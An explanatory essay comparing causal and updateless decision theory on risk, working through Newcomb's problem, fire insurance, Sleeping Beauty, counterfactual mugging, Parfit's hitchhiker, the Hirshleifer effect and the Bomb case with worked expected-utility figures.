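# How updateless and causal decision theory handle risk, and where they part in anthropic cases

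## The two theories and what it means to manage risk well

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, firm or program) ought to act when it does not know how things will turn out. Causal decision theory (CDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are rival accounts of this. A CDT agent takes in everything it has observed so far and then picks the act whose effects it expects to be best. A UDT agent works out which plan for every possible observation looked best before it observed anything, then carries out the part of that plan that fits what it sees.

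Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. UDT dates from 2009 and developed mostly on the discussion site LessWrong. The two theories lead to the same act in nearly all everyday choices. They differ when somebody has predicted the choice, when the agent forgets things, or when copies of the agent face the same choice. UDT's defenders expect it to manage risk better in these cases.

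### Expected utility, policies and priors

Both theories start from expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's standards. The expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If utility equals dollars, an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 50, the same as a sure $50. For most people, an extra dollar matters less the richer they are, so the sure $50 is better. A common model sets utility equal to the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

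The probabilities come from a prior, which is what the agent believes before it takes any observations into account. To update on an observation, the agent rules out the possibilities that the observation excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. For example, a fair die has a 1/6 chance of showing six, but someone who learns that the number is even updates that chance to 1/3. Economists call a judgement made before the observation *ex ante* and one made after it *ex post*.

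CDT can now be stated exactly. After observing *o*, the agent chooses the act *a* that maximises

EU(a) = Σ P(K given o) × U(a, K),

where the sum runs over what the philosopher David Lewis called dependency hypotheses, *K*. Each of these is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets Lewis's formula beside versions by Robert Stalnaker and Brian Skyrms, which agree with it in ordinary cases. What matters in the formula is that the probability of *K* does not change with *a*. The agent may learn about the world from what it has seen, but it gives no weight to the act as a sign of how the world already is.

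UDT has a different object of choice. A policy, *f*, is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might have (or a probability to each act, if the agent may toss coins). A history, *h*, is one complete course of events. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

EU(f) = Σ P(h given f) × U(h),

with the sum running over all histories, including those that its observations have already excluded. Then it looks up what *f* prescribes for the observation it has. This is in essence how McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule.

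The idea comes from Wei Dai, who proposed it in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai pictured the chooser as a program that can inspect its own source code, and asked what follows if the program returns one output rather than another on a given input. The same program returns the same output wherever it runs on that input, and so does any logically equivalent program, so one choice fixes what happens in all of those places. To get from outputs to consequences, Dai relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for an unsolved problem. This is still the weakest part of the theory, because nobody has a general method for computing P(h given f) when the link between policy and history is a logical one.

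Dai later changed one part of the proposal. The first version chose an output only for the input it had received, which can fail when the answers to different inputs have to fit together. Suppose an agent will see either a red card or a green one, and wins a prize only if its answer to red differs from the answer it would have given to green. If it picks each answer separately, it cannot ensure that they differ. The revised version, which McAllister labels UDT1.1, chooses the whole map from inputs to outputs at once, and the formula above describes that version.

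An agent that never updates can still use evidence, because its policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Dai gave an example in which balls are drawn without replacement from an urn holding five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The policy with the best average score always answers with the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 if the first ball was red. Ordinary updating gives the same probabilities.

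### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version with a predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes when the agent chooses.

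A CDT agent reasons that its choice now can't affect whether the million is there. If the probability that it is there is *q*, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* on average and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so taking both is better for every value of *q*. A UDT agent compares policies. Under the policy of taking one box, the million is there 99% of the time, for an average of $990,000. Under the policy of taking both, the agent gets $1,000 in 99% of cases and $1,001,000 in the rest, for an average of $11,000.

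The theories conflict even when the predictor is far from perfect. With these prizes, the one-box policy has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, uses this to design versions of the problem that a real experimenter could run, and defends taking both boxes in them. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and that even CDT favours taking one box in that case. Neal also notes that fifty-seven years of debate have brought no consensus.

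The theories disagree in this case about both dependence, meaning what counts as varying with the choice, and whether the agent updates on what it has seen before it chooses. MacDermott and colleagues separate these disagreements by drawing each problem as a causal diagram with an extra node for the agent's decision rule, which determines how it acts. Each theory then has a position on two scales, one for each disagreement.

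The scale of dependence has three positions. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an act as evidence and evaluates it by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent performs it. CDT evaluates an act by what would follow if an outside intervention set it, cutting it off from its own causes. Functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, also considers an outside intervention, but follows logical links as well as physical ones, so two runs of the same program count as varying together even with no signal between them. On the other scale, the agent chooses either an act based on what it has observed or a decision rule without conditioning on that observation.

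Newcomb's problem alone cannot separate the effects of these differences, so MacDermott and colleagues add two more cases. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing, and the predictor put the million in one box only if it expected the agent to take just that box on seeing it full. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent faces an opponent running identical source code. Each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The six combinations behave as follows.

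| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT, updating | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT, updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| EDT, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| CDT, updateless | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |

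In the plain Newcomb problem, changing CDT on either scale is enough to make it one-box. Surprisingly, updateless CDT one-boxes even though it uses only ordinary physical causation. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes it as the result of asking a CDT agent to choose a policy at the very start of its existence. The predictor has not yet looked at that point, so the agent's policy is among the causes of the prediction.

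With transparent boxes, only the updateless theories take one box. An agent that updates on seeing the million gains nothing by leaving the $1,000. Yet a CDT agent would commit to one-boxing beforehand if it could, because MacDermott and colleagues put its average winnings at $11,000 without the commitment and $990,010 with it. The twin prisoner's dilemma tests only dependence, since there is nothing to observe. Both forms of CDT defect because neither the agent's action nor its policy can causally affect the twin.

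UDT belongs in the bottom half of the table, and it cooperates in the twin case. It is less clear whether its notion of dependence is closer to EDT's or FDT's. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai meant the dependence to be evidential, but they prefer to treat it as logical causation. The question is hard to settle because neither UDT nor FDT is fully formalised. The two readings agree in all three columns.

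### Insurance, and when the theories agree

Defenders of UDT sometimes compare it to insurance, since both involve accepting a loss in some states of the world for a gain in others. The comparison can mislead because a CDT agent also buys insurance.

A homeowner has $100,000 in the bank and a house worth $300,000. There is a 1% chance that the house burns down this year, and an insurer offers full cover for $4,000, payable now. The expected loss from fire is only $3,000, so buying cover lowers the homeowner's expected wealth by $1,000. But if the homeowner's utility is logarithmic in wealth, buying has the higher expected utility. Going without cover has an expected utility of 0.99 × ln 400,000 + 0.01 × ln 100,000, which is 12.8854, while buying gives ln 396,000 for certain, which is 12.8892. The homeowner should therefore buy at this price, and at any premium up to about $5,500.

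Nothing in that sum is specific to CDT. A UDT householder compares the policy "buy if offered cover" with the policy "decline if offered cover", and the histories that follow the offer contribute the same two numbers. If there was some prior chance that no insurer would call, those histories add the same amount to both policies and drop out. In most years there is no fire and the $4,000 has bought nothing. But the householder paid while the question was open, when the loss and the possible gain were both still in view, and neither theory needs anything more than that. (If someone asks for the premium only after the fire has failed to happen, the case turns into the one known as counterfactual mugging, and the theories part.)

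Adding some information makes it plainer why they agree. Suppose a free inspection comes first. One house in five gets a bad report, and those houses have a 4.2% chance of fire; the rest have 0.2%. There are now four policies. Measured from the utility of keeping the full $400,000, they score as follows under the prior:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Buy only after a bad report | −0.0042 |
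| Always buy | −0.0101 |
| Never buy | −0.0139 |
| Buy only after a good report | −0.0197 |

UDT selects the policy in the top row, which is to buy after a bad report and decline after a good one. A CDT householder waits for the report, updates on it, and makes the same choices. After a bad report, buying scores −0.0101 and declining scores −0.0582. After a good report, buying still scores −0.0101, but declining scores −0.0028.

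The match is no accident of the figures. In a case like this the score of a policy is a sum with one part for each possible observation:

EU(f) = Σ P(o) × EU(the act f prescribes for o, given o).

The act prescribed for a bad report appears only in the bad-report part of the sum, so we can maximise the whole sum by maximising each part separately. An agent that updates and then maximises does this, because the factor P(o) scales a part without changing which act is best in it.

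Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, state the corresponding result for sequential choices. An agent has perfect recall if it remembers everything it has seen and done. A strategy is time consistent if, at every point the agent actually reaches, no other plan for the remaining choices has higher expected utility. For an expected-utility maximiser with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal from the start if and only if it is time consistent. They add that, with perfect recall, it makes no difference whether the problem is modelled in parts or as a whole. This removes most of the apparent difference between a theory that selects acts and one that selects policies.

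Given the same prior and utilities, CDT and UDT agree when the agent's preferences follow expected utility, the agent forgets nothing, and no predictor, copy or twin makes other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy, except through the ordinary effects of the agent's acts.

Each condition keeps the sum separable. Expected utility is additive because it satisfies the independence axiom, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. Without that axiom, the best act after a bad report could depend on what would have happened after a good one. If the agent forgets, it can make the same observation more than once in a single history, so one prescribed act can take effect several times. A predictor links the parts of the sum directly. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example,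 the probability of seeing a full box depends on what the agent would do if it saw one.

### Three senses of managing risk better

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers in this field often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. The claim that UDT manages risk better has the same problem, since it can mean that UDT yields higher expected utility under the prior, that it does better given what the agent now knows, or that its results vary less. Only the first of these follows from the theory.

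By definition, UDT chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, so no other way of choosing can do better by that measure, provided the agent is right about how policy and history are linked. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000, against $11,000 for two-boxing. An opponent can accept this arithmetic and still question whether an agent that has since learned more should care about an average taken under the prior.

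UDT can do worse than CDT when judged by what the agent now knows. An agent that sees a full transparent box collects $1,000,000 if it follows UDT and $1,001,000 if it follows CDT. Defenders of CDT rely heavily on this kind of comparison. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box of the original problem and would advise taking both boxes whatever it contains. On this view, the fact that one-boxers end up richer proves little, since business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers but did not get rich by flying business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that defenders of CDT can accept that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction, while still holding that taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

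This suggests that the two theories do not conflict, because UDT tells us which policies are best and CDT tells us which acts are best. *Coherent Care*, an essay defending UDT, disagrees. It argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, and that good advice for one decision should not set it against the others. If we judge a way of deciding by applying it to a problem and averaging the results, UDT does better. The essay grants that UDT has a disadvantage, because it needs a prior that the problem does not supply, while CDT can work from whatever the agent believes at the moment of choice. The argument from common purpose is serious, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the purpose of an act is to do as well as possible from the agent's current situation.

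Variation in outcomes is a separate matter, and the word "risk" is most misleading here. In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, the standard deviation of the winnings (the usual measure of spread) is about $99,500 under either policy. UDT's advantage is entirely in its higher average. The worst case is worse for the one-boxer, who may get nothing, than for the two-boxer, who is sure of at least $1,000, so an agent that cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would take both boxes.

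The householder's caution came from the logarithmic utility function, not from UDT or CDT. If the householder's utility equals dollars, both theories recommend declining the insurance, since average wealth is $396,000 with it and $397,000 without it. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, makes a similar point about cases in which critics fault CDT for recommending a risky option when the sensible thing is to play safe. CDT recommends the risky option there only if the agent is assumed to be neutral about risk, and a risk-averse CDT agent can play safe. How much an agent minds risk is therefore a separate question from which decision theory it follows. This is also true of agents whose dislike of risk goes beyond what a flattening utility function produces, though their preferences may violate the independence axiom and so make the two theories disagree.

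### Sleeping Beauty

In all the cases so far, the agent has known who it is and when it is. An agent with self-locating uncertainty lacks some of that knowledge. It may know everything about how the world is and still not know which person or copy it is, or which moment it is in. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*.

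Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and between the two they give her a drug that erases her memory of the first waking. All the wakings feel the same, and Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty, who was certain beforehand that she would wake, learns nothing by waking. The other answer is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Elga defends 1/3 in two steps. First, if Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think it was Monday rather than Tuesday, so "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are equally likely. Second, the researchers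 could just as well toss the coin after waking her on Monday. If she then learned that it was Monday, the fair coin would still be untossed, and she should give heads a probability of 1/2. So "heads and Monday" is as likely as "tails and Monday". All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, so each has probability 1/3.

Elga acknowledges that it is awkward for Beauty's confidence in heads to drop from 1/2 to 1/3 when she has learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be and could foresee the drop the evening before. He explains the drop by saying that her place in time used to be irrelevant to the coin's outcome and is now relevant.

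The two answers follow from two general rules for reasoning about one's own location. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent reasons as if it were a random draw from the observers in the actual world. If each waking counts as an observer, Beauty keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 and splits the probability of tails equally between Monday and Tuesday, giving each 1/4. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an agent multiplies the probability of each possible world by the number of observers in the agent's situation in that world. Heads then has weight 1/2 × 1 and tails 1/2 × 2, so the probability of heads is 1/3 after rescaling. For problems where the same agent chooses repeatedly, writers also call this rule generalised thirding.

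Each rule has an uncomfortable consequence. Under SSA, if Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out the 1/4 probability she gave to Tuesday, and her probability for heads rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. If the coin has not yet been tossed, she is then two-thirds confident that a fair coin will land heads. SIA avoids this but is sensitive to the number of wakings or observers. If tails brought a thousand wakings, she would give heads a probability of 1/1,001 on no evidence beyond being awake. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* argues firmly for 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty but acknowledges that SIA seems to give unreasonable results for the Presumptuous Philosopher, who is all but certain of a cosmological theory simply because it implies more observers than its rival.

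A CDT agent cannot avoid the dispute, because its formula uses the probability of each dependency hypothesis given what the agent has observed, and on waking the agent has no such probability until it adopts SSA, SIA or some other rule. The UDT formula instead uses the prior, under which heads and tails each have probability 1/2, and evaluates whole histories, one containing a single waking and the other containing two. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that agents using SSA and agents using SIA can calculate different probabilities and still always make the same decision, depending on how they think their choices are linked. He therefore sets the probabilities aside and looks for the right decision directly, using a theory he describes as the anthropic version of UDT.

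## Accepting a known loss for the sake of what might have happened

The householder buys fire insurance before anyone knows whether the house will burn. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) described a case in which an agent is asked for money after the uncertainty is over. Omega, an honest being that is very good at predicting people, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100.

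Judged ex ante, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Judged ex post, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. A UDT agent therefore pays, and a CDT agent refuses.

In the fire insurance case, the act prescribed for an observation affected only that observation's part of the sum. Here the act prescribed for tails affects both parts. Paying costs $100 in the tails part, and whether the agent would pay determines whether Omega hands over $10,000 in the heads part. An agent that updates on tails drops the heads part from the sum, so it has no reason to pay.

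Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *p*, whatever the agent's policy, paying is worth $5,000 × *p* − $50 and refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − *p*), so paying is worth more whenever *p* is above 50.5%.

Nesov ruled out the easy justifications for paying. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, so it has promised nothing. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to protect. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches of the "many worlds" of quantum mechanics, so the $10,000 is only something that might have happened, not a prize that many counterparts of the agent receive elsewhere.

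### Parfit's hitchhiker

An older example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure but is easier to accept. A traveller is dying in the desert with no money, and a driver offers a lift into town in return for payment on arrival. In the version in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the fare is $100, both people are entirely selfish, and the driver is an expert at reading faces. A traveller who follows CDT can see that they will have no reason to pay once in town. They promise to pay anyway, but the driver can tell they are lying and refuses the lift, so the traveller dies.

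Suppose the traveller values survival at $1,000,000 and the driver reads 99% of faces correctly. The policy of paying on arrival is worth 0.99 × $999,900, or about $989,900. The policy of keeping the money is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. A UDT traveller follows the first policy and usually gets the ride.

By the time the traveller reaches a cash machine, the ride is over and paying is a pure loss of $100, just as it is with Omega. Paying the driver is easier because the ride has saved the traveller's life, whereas someone who pays Omega has gained nothing. CDT treats the two payments alike because neither can cause the benefit it is meant to be for. UDT also treats them alike, because in both cases the benefit depends on the policy. Anyone who wants to pay the driver but not Omega needs some further principle, perhaps that an agent should honour a bargain only if it has gained from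 it.

### What a CDT agent would commit to

A CDT agent that knew about Omega's game in advance would want to be an agent that pays. Nesov suggested a contract with a third party, under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses to pay Omega. After tails, the agent would lose $100 by paying and $1,000 by refusing, so CDT recommends paying. CDT also recommends signing the contract if Omega has not yet made its prediction, because signing will help cause that prediction. If the agent's utility equals dollars, it should be willing to spend up to $4,950 on the contract.

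*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on LessWrong, describes this as a dynamic inconsistency. CDT and EDT agents refuse Omega's request when it comes, but would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them beforehand. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* states the principle that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out. The principle fails here, even for an agent that updates properly and knows it will choose rationally later, because adopting the plan affects Omega's prediction, which has already been made by the time the agent has to pay.

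An agent in this position has a motive to change itself. If it can rewrite its own decision procedure, it can resolve once and for all to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to, had it known what was coming. It needs no third party for this, and it doesn't need to know the particular game. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls the result "Son of CDT" and shows that it differs from a UDT agent.

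Suppose a CDT agent rewrites itself on Monday. If Omega studies the agent on Tuesday and then tosses its coin, the agent pays on tails, because the change on Monday was a cause of the prediction. But if Omega studied the agent on Sunday and tosses the coin on Tuesday, resolving on Monday to pay can't affect the prediction. The resolution would bring an even chance of losing $100 and no gain, so its causal value would be −$50, and the agent would not resolve to pay in such cases. An EDT agent that rewrote itself on Monday would still pay, because it could treat its resolution as evidence of what Omega saw on Sunday.

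CDT agents would therefore turn themselves only partly into UDT agents if they could. They would become updateless about predictions still to come but keep following CDT for those already made. So the argument from commitment does not apply to an agent that meets Omega before it has had a chance to change, which is the case Nesov described.

### News that comes too early for insurance

The fire policy can easily become a counterfactual mugging. At the end of a year with no fire, an insurer phones the householder and asks for $4,000. The insurer explains that it foresaw the householder would pay when asked, so it would have covered the loss, minus the same $4,000, if the house had burned. If this is true, the policy of paying leaves the householder with $396,000 whether or not there is a fire. The policy of refusing leaves $400,000 in a safe year and $100,000 after a fire. These are the same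 prospects that ordinary insurance offered, so a UDT householder pays. A CDT householder, who knows that there was no fire, compares $396,000 with $400,000 and refuses.

In both arrangements, a person gives up money in one state of the world to receive money in another. Omega uses prediction to limit the reward to people who would pay. Insurers don't need to predict anyone's conduct because they collect the premium first and cover only the people who have paid it, so nobody can decline cover and then claim it for the year of a fire.

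Economists have studied what happens when news arrives before the parties can sign an agreement. Suppose two farmers know that one of them will harvest 100 sacks of grain and the other none, and each is equally likely to be the lucky one. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they keep. Without an agreement, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0, which is 5. If they agree to share equally, each is sure of 50 sacks and a utility of √50, or about 7.07. But if a forecaster announces who the lucky farmer is before they sign, that farmer will refuse to share, because keeping everything gives a utility of 10. Judged before the announcement, the forecast lowers each farmer's expected utility from 7.07 to 5. Each would have given up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to prevent the announcement, since √25 is 5.

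Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that, in general, a community of risk-averse people would pay an informed outsider not to reveal the state of the world before they trade. The result depends on people having different endowments. In Hirshleifer's main numerical example, everyone has the same endowment, 200 units of corn in a good year and 80 in a bad one. Public news about which year is coming leaves expected utility unchanged at 9.5370, because these people had no risks to exchange. The news does harm once some people own more of the good-year corn and others more of the bad-year corn.

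The loss of insurance through early news is now called the Hirshleifer effect, although Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with noticing it first. Hatchondo also cites a survey of families with a hereditary risk of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57% of those interviewed declined a free genetic test. One reason people gave was that they might lose their health insurance.

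News doesn't harm farmers who have already signed, and it can help when people are able to act on it, as when a frost warning gives a farmer time to cover the crop. *The Two Faces of Information* (2021) presents a model in which public information both helps people protect themselves and makes it harder for them to share risk with others.

UDT farmers could avoid the harm by sharing the harvest even after the announcement, but whether they would share depends on what links the two farmers. The table gives one farmer's expected utility, judged before the announcement, for three kinds of neighbour.

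| What the neighbour does when lucky | Policy of sharing when lucky | Policy of keeping everything |
|---|---|---|
| Shares only with a farmer who would have shared | 7.07 | 5.00 |
| Never shares | 3.54 | 5.00 |
| Always shares | 7.07 | 8.54 |

A UDT farmer who cares only about their own grain shares it only in the case in the top row. The insurance parallel holds only if the other party's conduct depends on the agent's policy. That dependence is stipulated in Omega's case, and it would also exist between two farmers who ran the same program. It may not exist between ordinary neighbours who can't read each other's intentions, and without it a UDT farmer keeps the grain, just as a CDT farmer does. Both kinds of farmer can address this by signing a sharing agreement in advance.

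Everyday analogies often bring in other reasons to pay. One of the first commenters on Nesov's post imagined a prize draw with two tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. While you are out, a friend spends $100 on one for you and picks the loser. Several readers thought you should repay the friend, but others pointed out that doing so protects the friendship and encourages similar favours, which are ordinary causal benefits. And nothing in the story suggests that the friend would have kept a winning ticket from someone unwilling to pay for a losing one.

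### When an updateless agent refuses

Whether a UDT agent pays Omega depends on the stakes and on how much the agent minds risk, so paying doesn't mean that it likes gambles. Suppose the agent has $1,000 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. If it pays, it ends up with $900 on tails and $1,000 plus the prize on heads. If it refuses, it keeps $1,000 either way.

| Prize on heads | Expected utility of paying | Expected utility of refusing | UDT policy |
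|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 8.0540 | 6.9078 | Pay |
| $101 | 6.9032 | 6.9078 | Refuse |

With the $101 prize, paying still brings an average gain of 50 cents, so an agent whose utility equalled dollars would accept. The agent in the table needs a prize of more than about $111 to make up for the risk. An agent with the same kind of utility function but only $101 would refuse even the $10,000 prize, because on tails it would be left with a single dollar. A CDT agent refuses all these offers once it knows the coin landed tails, however large the prize and however much it likes risk.

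Paying Omega differs most from buying insurance in its effect on uncertainty. Fire insurance replaced an uncertain fortune with a certain one, while the policy of paying Omega replaces a certain $1,000 with an even chance of $900 or $11,000, a standard deviation of $5,050. If managing risk means reducing spread, the CDT agent manages it better here. The UDT agent's advantage is that the gamble was worth taking by its own utility function and under its prior.

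The best policy also depends on the agent's prior. Another commenter on Nesov's post proposed a rival to Omega, "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. An agent that thought it had more than about a one in three chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega would do better on average with a policy of refusing.

### Reasons for paying

*Disentangling four motivations* examines what could persuade an agent that does not already follow UDT to pay. It acknowledges at the outset that acting updatelessly roughly means doing what looks bad from one's current perspective. Commitment is one of its four answers, subject to the limits shown by the Monday example.

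An agent may also pay because it cares about what happens in other possible worlds. If an EDT agent believes that the heads world exists and that a counterpart there receives $10,000 if and only if it pays here, it can decide to pay without changing its decision theory. If utility equals dollars, it should pay as long as it gives the counterpart's money more than a hundredth of the weight it gives its own. (With a prize of $101, the weight would have to be above 99%.) Unlike commitment, this reason is available to an agent that has had no time to prepare. It is not available to an orthodox CDT agent, because that agent's payment has no effects in any other world. It also requires that the other world exist, or that the agent care about worlds that don't, and Nesov set up the coin toss to make the other world's existence very doubtful. If Omega bets on a digit of π instead of tossing a coin,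 the other world is impossible.

The agent might also suspect that it is a simulation. Omega could make its prediction by running a copy of the agent and asking the copy for $100, and the agent couldn't tell whether it was the copy. Even a CDT agent can have this reason to pay, because the copy's payment causes Omega to reward the original. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the copy or the original, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same figure as before but without appeal to the prior. The agent should pay if it thinks the probability that it is the copy is greater than 1 in 101.

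That calculation assumes that the copy wants the original to have the money, but *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that Omega could simulate a copy that doesn't. If the agent wants to make paperclips, Omega can simulate a version that reasons in the same way but wants to make staplers. Omega still learns how the agent would choose, and neither version has any reason to help the other. A simulation of a very complex agent might also be too crude to choose as the original would. Omega would also be lying if it told a simulated agent that the coin landed tails when the real one landed heads, and Nesov's story assumes that Omega is honest. The agent also needs a rule for self-locating uncertainty, and some pairings of a decision theory with such a rule, such as CDT with SSA or EDT with SIA, lead agents to accept sets of bets that lose money whatever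 happens.

The remaining motivation for UDT is dissatisfaction with the alternatives. Someone may reject CDT because it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and reject EDT because it can advise against a harmless act merely for being bad news. A stronger complaint, according to the essay, is that any theory that updates has to rely on a rule such as SSA or SIA, and all such rules have strange consequences. UDT needs no such rule, but an agent that adopts it for this reason still needs a prior, and the complaint doesn't help it choose one.

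A symmetric version of the mugging offers a further argument. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Whatever the result, an agent that always pays gains $9,900 and an agent that always refuses gains nothing. The agent that pays doesn't take a loss for the sake of a world that didn't happen, so the objection to such sacrifices doesn't apply. A CDT agent still refuses, because Omega has already settled whether it will hand over the prize, and refusing saves $100. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem, and someone who takes both boxes there won't be persuaded by this argument.

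### The Bomb case

If the prior is the right standard, it should still be right when the known loss is much worse than $100. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) tests this with a case called Bomb, which targets FDT but raises the same problem for UDT.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent's choice and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted "right". The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

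The agent's policy specifies which box to take if it sees the bomb. If the policy is to take the right box, the predictor almost certainly foresees this, and the agent loses $100. If the policy is to take the left box, the predictor almost certainly leaves that box empty and the agent loses nothing, but it has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. Under the prior, taking the left box is the better policy unless the agent considers such a death more than 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar. People accept far greater risks of death to save $100. However, this policy requires the agent to take the left box even when it sees the bomb inside.

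MacAskill argues that this breaks a basic requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. CDT and EDT meet the requirement here by taking the right-hand box.

Defenders reply that the case focuses on an extraordinarily rare failure. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) points out that agents who take the left box will find a bomb in it in only one of a trillion trillion cases. In all the others, they keep both their lives and their $100. The essay likens the objection to judging air travel by the passengers of a plane that crashed. The comparison supports the policy, but passengers in a falling plane can't get off, whereas the agent in front of the bomb can still take the other box. Defenders have to justify going through with the policy at that point, and the rarity of the situation doesn't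 make it any less bad for the agent who is in it.

Abram Demski does address this in a reply to MacAskill beneath the essay. He argues that a decision problem should always come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it. In Bomb, that procedure includes the predictor's error rate and therefore the cases in which the left box is empty, so we should judge a decision theory by its results across all the cases the procedure produces. On this view, MacAskill treats one outcome of the problem as the whole problem. A critic can answer that agents do find themselves in particular situations, and that an agent looking at a bomb wants to know what to do about it. Much of the disagreement is about what a decision problem is.

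MacAskill has another, much weaker argument against judging by the prior. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. The prior seems to favour avocado, although you should obviously choose hummus. Demski correctly answers that the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer, which is the same point as with the urn and the house inspection.

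Another commenter, who is sympathetic to UDT, noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw an empty left box, UDT recommends the right box to an agent that sees a bomb. The predictor never tested how the agent responds to bombs, so that part of the agent's policy did not influence her prediction. The conflict arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb, because the agent must then consider that it may be the simulation. A purely selfish agent could reason that if it is the simulation, it will vanish whatever it does, and if it is real, the left box will kill it, so it should take the right box. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories and does not mark anyone in them as "me". The commenter thought this was acceptable for a machine that people design, but a real difficulty for humans, who may well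 have such values.

MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to everything, including characters and dispositions as well as acts. Under this "global" CDT, it can be right to be a person who pays the driver in Parfit's example, even though the payment itself is a mistake. This explains most of the appeal of committing in advance. It gives no reason to pay Omega to an agent that never had the chance to choose its disposition, and MacAskill would not consider that a flaw.

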